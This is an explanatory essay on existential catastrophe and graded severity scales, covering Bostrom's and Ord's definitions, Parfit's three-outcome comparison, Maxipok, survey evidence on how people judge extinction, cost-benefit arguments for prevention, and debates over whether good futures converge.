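# Graded Scales of Catastrophe and the Existential Threshold

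## What is an existential catastrophe, and what would a graded scale measure instead?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. An existential risk is the risk of such an event. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and risk researchers have used these terms to separate a small class of possible disasters from all others, including wars, famines and pandemics that kill millions of people but leave humanity with a future. The line between the two groups is called the existential threshold, and it doesn't show how disasters on the same side compare. A severity scale would show this by assigning events to ordered levels, or to numbers, according to how bad they are, much as meteorologists assign hurricanes to categories.

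### The definitions of Bostrom and Ord

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper, but later authors usually quote the definition in his article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012), published in the journal *Global Policy*. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to cause either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential for "desirable future development".

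In Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life" is wider than *Homo sapiens* and leaves room for successors. He includes "premature" because intelligent life may well have to end some day whatever anyone does. He counts human extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, meaning a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. "Desirable" requires a value judgement about which developments qualify. The 2002 version, which Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes beside the later one, contained neither "premature" nor "desirable".

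Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. The third is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. The fourth is subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them. In one form of stagnation, which Bostrom calls plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below what was possible, and never resumes. Plateauing counts as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies from it, because humanity never achieves what it could have.

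In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the most obvious way this could happen. Ord sorts the possibilities by the kind of future humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but has taken a terrible form. Humanity is locked in when it enters a state of society that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. One of his examples is a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion, where people go on living, perhaps for a very long time. Ord explicitly excludes a new dark age from which humanity eventually recovers, terrible as that would be.

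In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he says a permanent collapse still counts as an existential catastrophe if some very minor kinds of flourishing remain possible, or if there is a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the thresholds vague, requiring only that the greater part of the potential be gone and very little remain. He also declines to say precisely how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether existential catastrophe would be better defined as a loss of expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability) than as a loss of potential.

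Neither definition requires a sudden or visible disaster. Ord dates a climate catastrophe from the point of no return, which could come long before the worst of the harm. He also compares a civilisation that permanently gives up technological progress to parents who choose not to educate their child. There is no immediate suffering, but the long-term outcome may already be catastrophic.

### Bostrom's grid

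Before singling out existential risks, Bostrom places them in a diagram that covers misfortunes of every size. One axis is scope, the size of the population at risk. The other is severity, or how badly the event would affect that population.

On the scope axis, personal events affect one person, and local events affect a region or a distinct group. Global events affect all or a large part of the people alive. Trans-generational events affect numerous generations, and pan-generational events affect all, or almost all, future generations. On the severity axis, an imperceptible harm is barely noticeable, an endurable harm is significant but doesn't completely ruin people's quality of life, and a crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. The examples in this table are Bostrom's.

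| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one original Picasso | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential catastrophe |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Global dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming of 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
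| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

The best-known definition of existential risk came with a graded scheme, in which existential risk is one region among many. Crushing misery counts as existential if it is permanent, but not if it lifts after thirty generations.

Bostrom notes that the scope and severity axes could both extend further. Scope could go beyond pan-generational to cosmic, where a disaster would also leave the part of the universe within our reach unable to produce intelligent beings. Severity could go beyond crushing to hellish, which covers states much worse than death. He does not explore either category, but including them means that existential catastrophes could themselves differ in size.

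The grid does not put all risks in a single order. Bostrom claims that risks of equal probability become more serious towards the upper right. One event therefore ranks above another if it is higher on one axis and no lower on the other, as a genocide is compared with a recession in one country. This rule cannot rank a genocide against the thinning of the ozone layer, which is wider in scope but less severe. Converting the grid into a single scale requires deciding how much additional scope makes up for a given drop in severity.

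There is room for argument about the placing of events too. Ageing kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes of death, and Bostrom puts it in the crushing, trans-generational cell. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay on such classifications, objects in effect that ageing affects every individual in a population without affecting the population as a whole: individuals grow old and die, and the lineage continues. The number of levels has changed as well. An earlier version of the grid, in the introduction to Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, stopped at trans-generational scope, apart from the cosmic extension, and defined that level as affecting all the generations that could come to exist. The later version split it in two. (Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger have since adapted the grid for a scale of their own.)

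### Where global catastrophe begins

Below the existential threshold, the literature has one other established category, the global catastrophe, which is a disaster that does serious harm worldwide. Its lower limit is unsettled. Bostrom and Cirkovic give no sharp definition of their term "global catastrophic risk", only clear cases on either side of the limit. A disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small, while one that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, such as an influenza pandemic, qualifies. They see no need for a precise cut-off between these points.

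Later writers have often treated the upper figure as a minimum. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports that global catastrophes are events causing roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage "or more". ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, likewise gives the figure as one example of how definitions vary by threshold. This reading is stricter than the original text supports, but it is understandable because people who want to classify events need a number.

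The other number in use is a tenth of humanity, which comes from the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that works on the governance of such risks. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, its report by Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), applied the term, as ScienceAlert quotes it, to events that would kill approximately a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact". The foundation has since become more cautious. Its *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* says that people have sometimes used a definition of more than 10 percent of the population killed or seriously harmed, but that a precise cut-off may be neither possible nor meaningful. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks* refers only to "a large part of humanity, across multiple continents".

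With a world population of about 8.2 billion, a tenth is 820 million people, which is 82 times the 10 million figure. Ten million deaths would be about 0.12 percent of humanity. If the lower limit on Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition is nearer to 10,000 deaths, which their text allows, the ratio could be as high as 82,000. Unlike the 10 million figure, the tenth also rises as the population grows.

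The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1 to 5 percent of the world population, according to the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects. It was a global catastrophe by the standard of 10 million deaths, but even the highest estimate is well short of a tenth of humanity. He also cites modelling in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than 5 billion people, mostly through crop failure and famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Another team of modellers expects much less smoke and a milder outcome. A war that killed 5 billion people would pass both limits. Yet with 3 billion survivors it might still fall short of the existential threshold, in which case it would share a category with a pandemic that killed 20 million.

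Deaths are countable, so one could divide that category by deaths alone, at 10 million, 100 million and a billion, say. But a death count would miss much of what Bostrom and Ord had in mind, such as plateauing, which would score zero. Measuring financial damage has a similar problem, and combining it with deaths requires an exchange rate. Both of Bostrom and Cirkovic's pairs of figures equate one death with a million dollars of damage, a rate they neither state nor defend. A scale that extends to existential catastrophe would have to measure something broader, such as how much of the value of humanity's future an event removes, which is much harder to observe than a death toll.

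### Severity, probability and the kind of scale

The word "severity" is confusing because its meaning varies. In the 2008 version of the grid, it covered scope, intensity and probability together. In the 2012 version, it covers only how badly an event affects the people within its scope. The most useful meaning for comparing disasters lies between these two. It is how bad an event would be overall if it happened, including how many people would suffer and for how long, but not how likely the event is.

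Baum gives the standard technical definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. By this definition, a 10 percent chance of 10 million deaths and a 1 percent chance of 100 million deaths are equal risks, since each comes to an expected one million deaths. A severity scale should still rank the second event higher, because it would kill ten times as many people if it occurred.

Asteroids show why it helps to keep probability and damage separate. Astronomers have now identified the paths of 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century. The astronomers' work has made the probability of an impact much clearer but has not changed how much damage one would do.

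Specialists also confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis cites a paper on research-related pandemics that gives each pandemic a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this means that most pandemics carry no risk of extinction, which is implausible. The authors presumably meant that one pandemic in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe.

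An ordinal scale gives only the order of its levels, whereas a ratio scale also shows how many times greater one value is than another. Hurricane categories are ordinal. A category 4 storm is stronger than a category 2 storm, but not twice as strong in any useful sense. Wind speed, which determines the category, is measured on a ratio scale, and 150 miles an hour is twice 75. Doubling the wind speed does not double the harm, because the wind's pressure on a wall quadruples and the damage also depends on the buildings. The top category has no upper limit, so storms of 160 and 200 miles an hour are both category 5.

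For some decisions, knowing the order of the levels is enough. A government could decide, for example, that any event above level 3 triggers an international response. But trade-offs also require knowing how much worse one level is than another. Suppose that one programme would remove a 10 percent chance of a level 3 disaster and another, at the same cost, would remove a 1 percent chance of a level 5 disaster. If level 5 is ten times as bad as level 3, the programmes are equally valuable. If it is a thousand times as bad, the second is worth a hundred times as much as the first.

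People disagree about that ratio at the top of the scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than any lesser one depends very sensitively on contested questions of value, above all on how much weight to give the lives of people who might exist in future. This raises the questions of whether a single line is enough for the decisions people want to base on it, and whether anyone can define the levels of a finer scale without dispute.

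## Why treat existential catastrophes as a class of their own?

The case for a separate class goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Philosophy Now's *Whats The Worst That Could Happen* quotes. Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks each is worse than the last and asks which of the two differences is greater. He thinks most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he believes the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

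If we count only deaths, the first difference is 99 times the second. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the smaller war kills about 8.12 billion and the larger one kills another 82 million. Parfit's answer depends on also counting the people who would have lived later. Suppose there would be 10¹⁶ of them, which Bostrom gave as a conservative estimate in his *Global Policy* article. A steady population of one billion, each living a hundred years, would reach that total in a billion years. Suppose also that the survivors of the smaller war recover completely, and that a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short. The second difference is then about 1.2 million times the first.

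Parfit doesn't need a number that large, because on the same suppositions the second difference is greater if more than about 8 billion people would have lived after the war, roughly the number alive now. The supposition about recovery matters more. If the survivors recover only with probability *p*, the smaller war already destroys a fraction 1 − *p* of the expected future. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the deaths in the war itself hardly affect the comparison, so the second difference is greater only if *p* is more than one half.

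### From astronomical waste to Maxipok

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended the count beyond the Earth, beginning with the lives lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If computers powered by those stars could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom relies only on these figures being huge, not on their exact values.

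Bostrom concludes from this that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now could bring settlement forward by years or decades at most. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of 10 million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. Bostrom reduces the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" His title referred to the loss from delay, but later writers often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from never expanding at all, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

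This reasoning led to the Maxipok rule. In the version quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, anyone pursuing the impartial good should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb, and it applies only to impartial concern, so it doesn't require people to neglect their children or break their promises.

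Suppose one programme would certainly prevent a pandemic that kills 100 million people, and another, at the same cost, would lower the probability of existential catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.99 percent. Maxipok favours the second, unless preventing the pandemic would reduce existential risk by as much. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the second programme saves an expected 10¹² lives, ten thousand times as many as the first. A finer scale is of little use to someone who follows the rule. Below the existential threshold, an event's severity matters only as evidence of whether it makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Among futures that avoid existential catastrophe, the rule gives no reason to prefer a splendid one to a mediocre one. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objects partly to this.

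### What the argument takes for granted

Non-utilitarians can accept this too, but it depends on several premises. Future lives must on the whole be worth living, and their existence must make the world better. Their value must add up, so that one person's happiness doesn't count for less because many other people are happy too. The person deciding must also be willing to follow expected value even when the chance of making a difference is tiny.

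Bostrom thinks some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Diversity may be part of what makes a future good, and each extra billion people may add less of it than the last. His conclusion still holds as long as some significant part of the good adds up. He makes a similar allowance for discounting, which gives benefits less weight the later they arrive, but the argument leaves much less room for it. At a constant discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future in which every year is as good as this one is worth only about 100 present years. At 7 percent it is worth about 14. The argument works only if moral goods should not be discounted, as utilitarians commonly hold, or if the discount rate falls towards zero.

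There is an empirical premise too, which is that humanity will last a very long time if it gets through the present danger. A simple model in *High risk, low reward*, a paper for the journal *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, brings out how much depends on it. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, and each brings the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

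V = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth four centuries. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth nearly a thousand. If somebody reduces this century's risk, *r*, by a fraction *f*, the chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r* on average, where *v* is the value of one century, so the gain is *fv*, whatever the level of risk. Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than the value of one century, because the dangers of later centuries remain.

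More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20 percent, and about 5 million times when it is 0.02 percent. The other way to get an astronomical value is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The paper treats this as possible but poorly supported.

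Under the simple model, with 20 percent risk and, say, ten billion lives per century, extinction would cancel an expected 40 billion future lives, even if the survivors of the smaller war recovered at once. Parfit's second difference is still greater than the first, but only by a factor of about five, which would fit on an ordinary severity scale.

### Moral views that weaken or reverse it

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be harmed. Parfit (2017) argued that principles of this kind imply that it would not be worse if there were no future people, and that nobody would be acting wrongly if everyone now alive chose to have no children, ending human history. He called such principles "deeply mistaken", given what our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years. That will persuade people who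 already think unrealised achievements are a loss, but person-affecting theorists deny that they are.

Extinction is still bad on a person-affecting view, because it kills everyone alive. Bostrom assumed that each of 6 billion people would lose about 40 years of life, and judged the total loss comparable to the continuing toll of poverty, hunger and disease. A utilitarian who holds this view should treat existential risk as very important but not as the dominant concern. The view compares Parfit's three outcomes by the number of deaths, so the first difference is 99 times the second, and the existential threshold marks only the last percent of the scale.

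Bostrom brings the large numbers back by arguing that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from a settled galaxy, if medicine learned to halt ageing. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1 percent. If each of them could enjoy billions of years of life, even a 1 percent chance would have enormous expected value. But the same reasoning makes speed matter as well as safety, since everyone who dies of old age before the breakthrough would miss out on these longer lives. It also assumes that extra years and greater mental powers keep adding to a person's welfare almost without limit, which Bostrom admits is not obvious.

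Views that give priority to reducing suffering can pose a stronger challenge to treating existential catastrophes as a separate class. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, note that some ethical theories count extinction as bad only insofar as it causes widespread suffering. Suppose that one in a thousand of Parfit's future people would have a life of misery. Out of 10¹⁶ lives, that is 10¹³, more than a thousand times the present population. Someone who thinks the happiness of the others cannot make up for this may conclude that the war that kills everyone is better than the war that kills 99 percent. This reverses even the ranking that Parfit took for granted. The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, since the survivors might be the only ones able to prevent suffering elsewhere, including among animals.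 But on this view the worst outcome would be a long future full of misery, and painless extinction does not belong in the same category.

Concern for other species raises a similar doubt. Bostrom's definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", so other animals count only as possible successors to humanity. Humans kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year. If most of those lives are bad and the practice would continue, human survival causes harm that the arithmetic above leaves out, and giving animals enough weight could make the value of human survival negative. Human survival could also benefit animals, since no other species can deflect an asteroid. Anyone who counts animals needs to forecast how humans will treat them before judging how bad human extinction would be.

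### How people judge the three outcomes

Parfit guessed what most people would say, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 percent to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last (83 percent of the British control group) then judged which difference was greater.

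Other groups read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future after anything short of extinction. A fourth read that humanity recovered fully and went on to a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the share of participants with the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they judged the second difference greater.

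| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's guess was right, and the control figures, if anything, overstate agreement with his own view. The study's smaller catastrophe kills 80 percent of people, so the first difference in deaths is only four times the second, compared with 99 times in his version. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think about the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions fit this explanation, although the effect of sterilisation in the US sample narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants who did better on a test of reflective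 thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

This does not show that people would agree with Parfit if they thought harder. After the reminder, half of the British group and most of the American group still judged the first difference greater. Nearly a quarter of the British group did so even when the scenario included full recovery and a wonderful future. Some of them may hold a person-affecting view. The 86 percent among people who work on existential risk comes from 28 respondents, recruited through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and similar groups, where Parfit's argument is familiar.

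Coleman and colleagues later asked different questions and didn't repeat the three-outcome comparison. In three surveys in the United States and China, between 66 and 70 percent of participants said that human extinction within a century would be bad. In one American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample had to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order.

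The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent for extinction to be the top priority. In China the figures were 15 and 40 percent. Someone who regarded extinction as a million times worse than other disasters would require a far lower probability. In one experiment, asking participants about the death of a city of a million people before asking about humanity lowered the required probability from 20 to 9.5 percent, but didn't change how they ranked extinction against other problems. Teaching participants to calculate expected value didn't change their priorities either, so an arithmetic error does not seem to explain why people rank health care above extinction.

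### World wars and genocide below the line

*Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a different complaint, that the line belittles the worst things that have happened. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classed genocide as a local disaster and wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The chapter calls this callous and objects to a standard that no event in recorded history could meet. It quotes the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread from the climate crisis, including ecosystem collapse, relocation and cultural disintegration.

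According to the chapter, the line also affects which research people notice. Bostrom had complained that a database of academic papers held 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. A similar search in March 2020 found 100 papers on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide, and the field had largely ignored the genocide research.

Bostrom's category of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation and permanent tyranny, which people would live through. The chapter is therefore wrong to claim that only an event that left nobody alive to record it could qualify. The chapter also argues that those who commit genocide seek to remake humanity permanently. A regime that succeeded in this everywhere would have caused an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

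The best reply is that the threshold sorts events by whether humanity can recover, not by how much the victims matter. Genocide sits in the "crushing" column of Bostrom's grid. Wars below the threshold also matter beyond the deaths they cause, because they leave societies more vulnerable to later disasters. Ord calls such events existential risk factors.

Critics could fairly respond that this doesn't fully answer the objection, since Maxipok is used to decide where to put effort as well as to sort catastrophes. Under it, a genocide matters for how it changes the odds of later survival. Anyone who believes that a genocide also matters for the sake of the people killed, and by an amount that could sometimes outweigh a small change in existential risk, needs some way to express how bad it is.

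### The cost-benefit case for prevention

Governments may not need to treat existential catastrophes as a separate class to justify spending on prevention. The standard reasoning is that the loss of future generations outweighs everything else. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that this would require a government to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minute reductions in risk, which no democracy could sustain. They instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which values a policy by how much citizens would pay to reduce their own risk of death.

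One definition of a global catastrophe requires at least 5 billion deaths, far above the thresholds used elsewhere. Combining Ord's estimates for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence gives at least a 17 percent chance of such an event over the next hundred years. This implies that an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident in that period.

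Their package of measures includes better vaccines and laboratory safety, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They project that it would cost less than 400 billion dollars over a decade and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit works out as follows:

- A catastrophe on their definition kills at least five ninths of a world population of under 9 billion. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points saves an expected 181,500 of 330 million Americans.
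- At 7 million dollars a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
- Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves 646 billion dollars, still well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The doubtful number is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley support with judgement rather than measurement. The costs would exceed the benefits only if the true reduction were below about 0.062 points, and they consider 0.5 points a better estimate.

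This method gives extinction no special weight. A catastrophe that kills everyone counts for about 1 percent more than one that kills 99 percent, much as it does on a person-affecting view. Yet the method justifies many of the measures that people worried about existential risk recommend. Shulman and Thornley expect further spending to add little, partly because precautions overlap. In their example, two measures would each cut a 1 percent existential risk in half, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a percentage point. This is a good argument to give a finance ministry, but it won't satisfy someone who accepts astronomical estimates of the number of future lives, for whom reducing the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point is worth 100 billion expected lives.

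The existential threshold still affects how to divide a fixed budget. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 percent. Nuclear war therefore ranks high in a cost-benefit analysis. A policy aimed at existential risk would move some of the money to pandemics and AI, unless the indirect effects of a nuclear war added enough existential risk to justify keeping it there.

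The distinction matters most for refuges, large shelters in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save very few of the people alive today, so nearly all their value comes from leaving a few survivors rather than none. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund them only as much as citizens want to pay out of concern for the future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think is enough to build extensive refuges.

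## Do possible futures divide into very good and nearly worthless ones?

Maxipok is good advice only if futures on the same side of the existential threshold are worth roughly the same. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, by the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013), doubted that Bostrom had shown this. Beckstead agreed that what matters most is how our actions affect the very long run, but he saw existential catastrophe as only the most extreme way for history to change course. He called all such lasting shifts "trajectory changes". One of his smaller examples is the drafting of the US Constitution, which could easily have turned out differently and is now hard to amend. Preventing extinction would do more good than improving social norms so that the future goes a millionth better, but working on norms might still be the better choice, depending on how hard each task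 is and how many people are already doing it.

In an email reply that Beckstead published with his essay, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many plausible futures vary continuously in value, the concept is less useful and people need a more complicated calculation. He expected something like a sharp division because extinction is all or nothing and because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. He also warned against weakening a principle just to make it more likely to be correct, since doing so repeatedly leads to "do what is best", which is indisputable but gives no guidance.

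### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In January 2026, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi turned Bostrom's condition into a precise claim and argued against it in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*. They compare any action, *x*, with a baseline, *b*, in which somebody simply wastes the time or money they could have used. Px is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens if they take the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future in that case, given that no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. Value is measured from the level of an existential catastrophe, so catastrophe counts as zero. The action is therefore worth PxKx and the baseline PbKb, and the difference between them splits into two parts:

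ΔEVx = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

Reducing the risk of extinction can make the future less valuable if humanity survives. In a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, new biological weapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth, creating a 1 percent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would cut this risk to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all future times.

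Leaving other dangers aside and setting Kb at 1, Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95. The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The net change is −0.04, so forming the government makes things worse. Under Maxipok, we should form it anyway, because only the existential impact counts. With a 5 percent loss of value, the government would be worth forming only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

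The example depends heavily on the harm lasting "at all future times". If it lasted for a thousand years out of a billion equally good ones, the loss would be 0.00000005 of the total value, and the world's governments should accept the proposed government. A defender of Maxipok could also point out that a real government of this kind might slide into permanent tyranny, which is itself an existential catastrophe. If there were a 2 percent chance of that, Maxipok would advise against the government too. The example rules this out by fixing the loss at exactly 5 percent, but nobody facing the decision could be so sure.

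Counting catastrophe as zero keeps the formula simple, but it treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. An action that replaced an eternity of misery with painless extinction would have no impact of either kind. Nor would getting a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) to produce a somewhat better future even if it kills us all. This is one of the projects MacAskill mentioned in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online discussion that Toby Tremlett hosted in 2025.

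MacAskill and Assadi then restate Maxipok as a claim that can be true or false: in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best on existential impact. Suppose one programme would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 90 to 91 percent, while another, at the same cost, would make the futures without catastrophe 2 percent better. If a future without catastrophe is currently worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, the first programme adds 0.01 in expected value and the second adds 0.018. The second is better overall but has no existential impact, so if choices like this are among the most important ones, the restated Maxipok is false.

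It would follow from Dichotomy and two further assumptions. Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures cluster at near-zero value and at very high value, with few in between. In the paper's version, this holds whatever we do, so no action can move the future into the gap. The further assumptions, which MacAskill and Assadi accept, are that people can meaningfully change the probability that the future falls in the near-zero cluster, and that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the distance between clusters.

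Maxipok may fail even if the good futures are all close in value. Suppose their values lie between 0.98 and 1, and a programme cuts existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, a gain of about 0.001. Moving humanity from the bottom of this range to the top would gain 0.02, roughly twenty times as much. Maxipok is safe only if that move is too hard to make, for instance because people have about as little influence over which good future humanity gets as over whether it gets a good one at all.

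### Would societies that survive converge?

The first defence of Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that good civilisations approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls towards it, while one that stays farther away escapes. Likewise, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value might go on to achieve 90 percent. In an extreme version, nearly all surviving civilisations end up as the same sort of society, either because they discover what is morally right or because cultural evolution forces them to converge. That society wouldn't have to be ideal, since Dichotomy requires only that the surviving futures be worth about the same.

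Their counterexample is an immortal dictator with power over the whole world. The future would then depend on what he wants. He might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear moral arguments in case they changed his mind. Evolutionary pressure wouldn't constrain him, because he would have no rivals. Even without a dictator, people who understood the pressures on their society could coordinate to resist them.

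A better argument for convergence relies on wealth. Suppose people's satisfaction is U = f(x) + g(y), where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on doing good. Each extra unit spent on oneself adds less satisfaction than the last, while each unit spent on doing good adds the same amount. Take someone who cares very little about doing good, with f(x) = ln(x) and g(y) = 0.001y. She spends her first 1,000 units on herself, since until then each one adds more than 0.001, and gives away the rest. With 10,000 units she gives away 90 percent, and with a million, 99.9 percent. If future people are enormously rich, even weakly altruistic people could devote most of the universe's resources to doing good.

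This argument suggests that people would be generous, but not that they would spend their money on the right things. Someone might spend the fortune on endless temples to a favoured god. Some selfish desires also never level off, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect as many star systems as possible. Others level off for each person but not for the group. If everybody wants to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

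One reader of the paper offered a partial defence. People who want to do whatever is morally best will be unsure what that is, but if they pool their evidence, their views should converge, and so should the futures they choose. This seems right for people with such an open-ended aim. As the reader admitted, it doesn't apply to people with fixed aims, because someone devoted to chickens and someone devoted to cows can agree on every fact and still want different things. The defence therefore works only if people with the open-ended aim hold most of the power.

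### An upper bound on value

Even without convergence, near-best futures would be common if they were easy to reach, and they might be if there is a limit to how good things can get. On what philosophers call bounded total utilitarianism, the value of an outcome *o* is

V(o) = f(v₁(o) + v₂(o) + … + vₙ(o))

Here vᵢ(o) is the wellbeing of possible person *i* in that outcome, or zero if the person never exists. The function f always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, for example, reaches 76 percent of its maximum when total wellbeing is 1 unit and 99.5 percent at 3 units. A future a billion times larger could add only another half a percent. If most surviving civilisations get past 3 units, most of them are nearly equal in value.

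At Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill described a future in which a very large population lives extremely well, without war or environmental damage, but never leaves the solar system. Civilisation could have reached about 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to the number of happy people, this future achieves less than one part in 10²² of the possible value. Most people would think it did far better than that. MacAskill also finds it problematic to give up this future for a 90 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of a future 20 times the size, although the proportional view favours that gamble because its expected value is twice as high.

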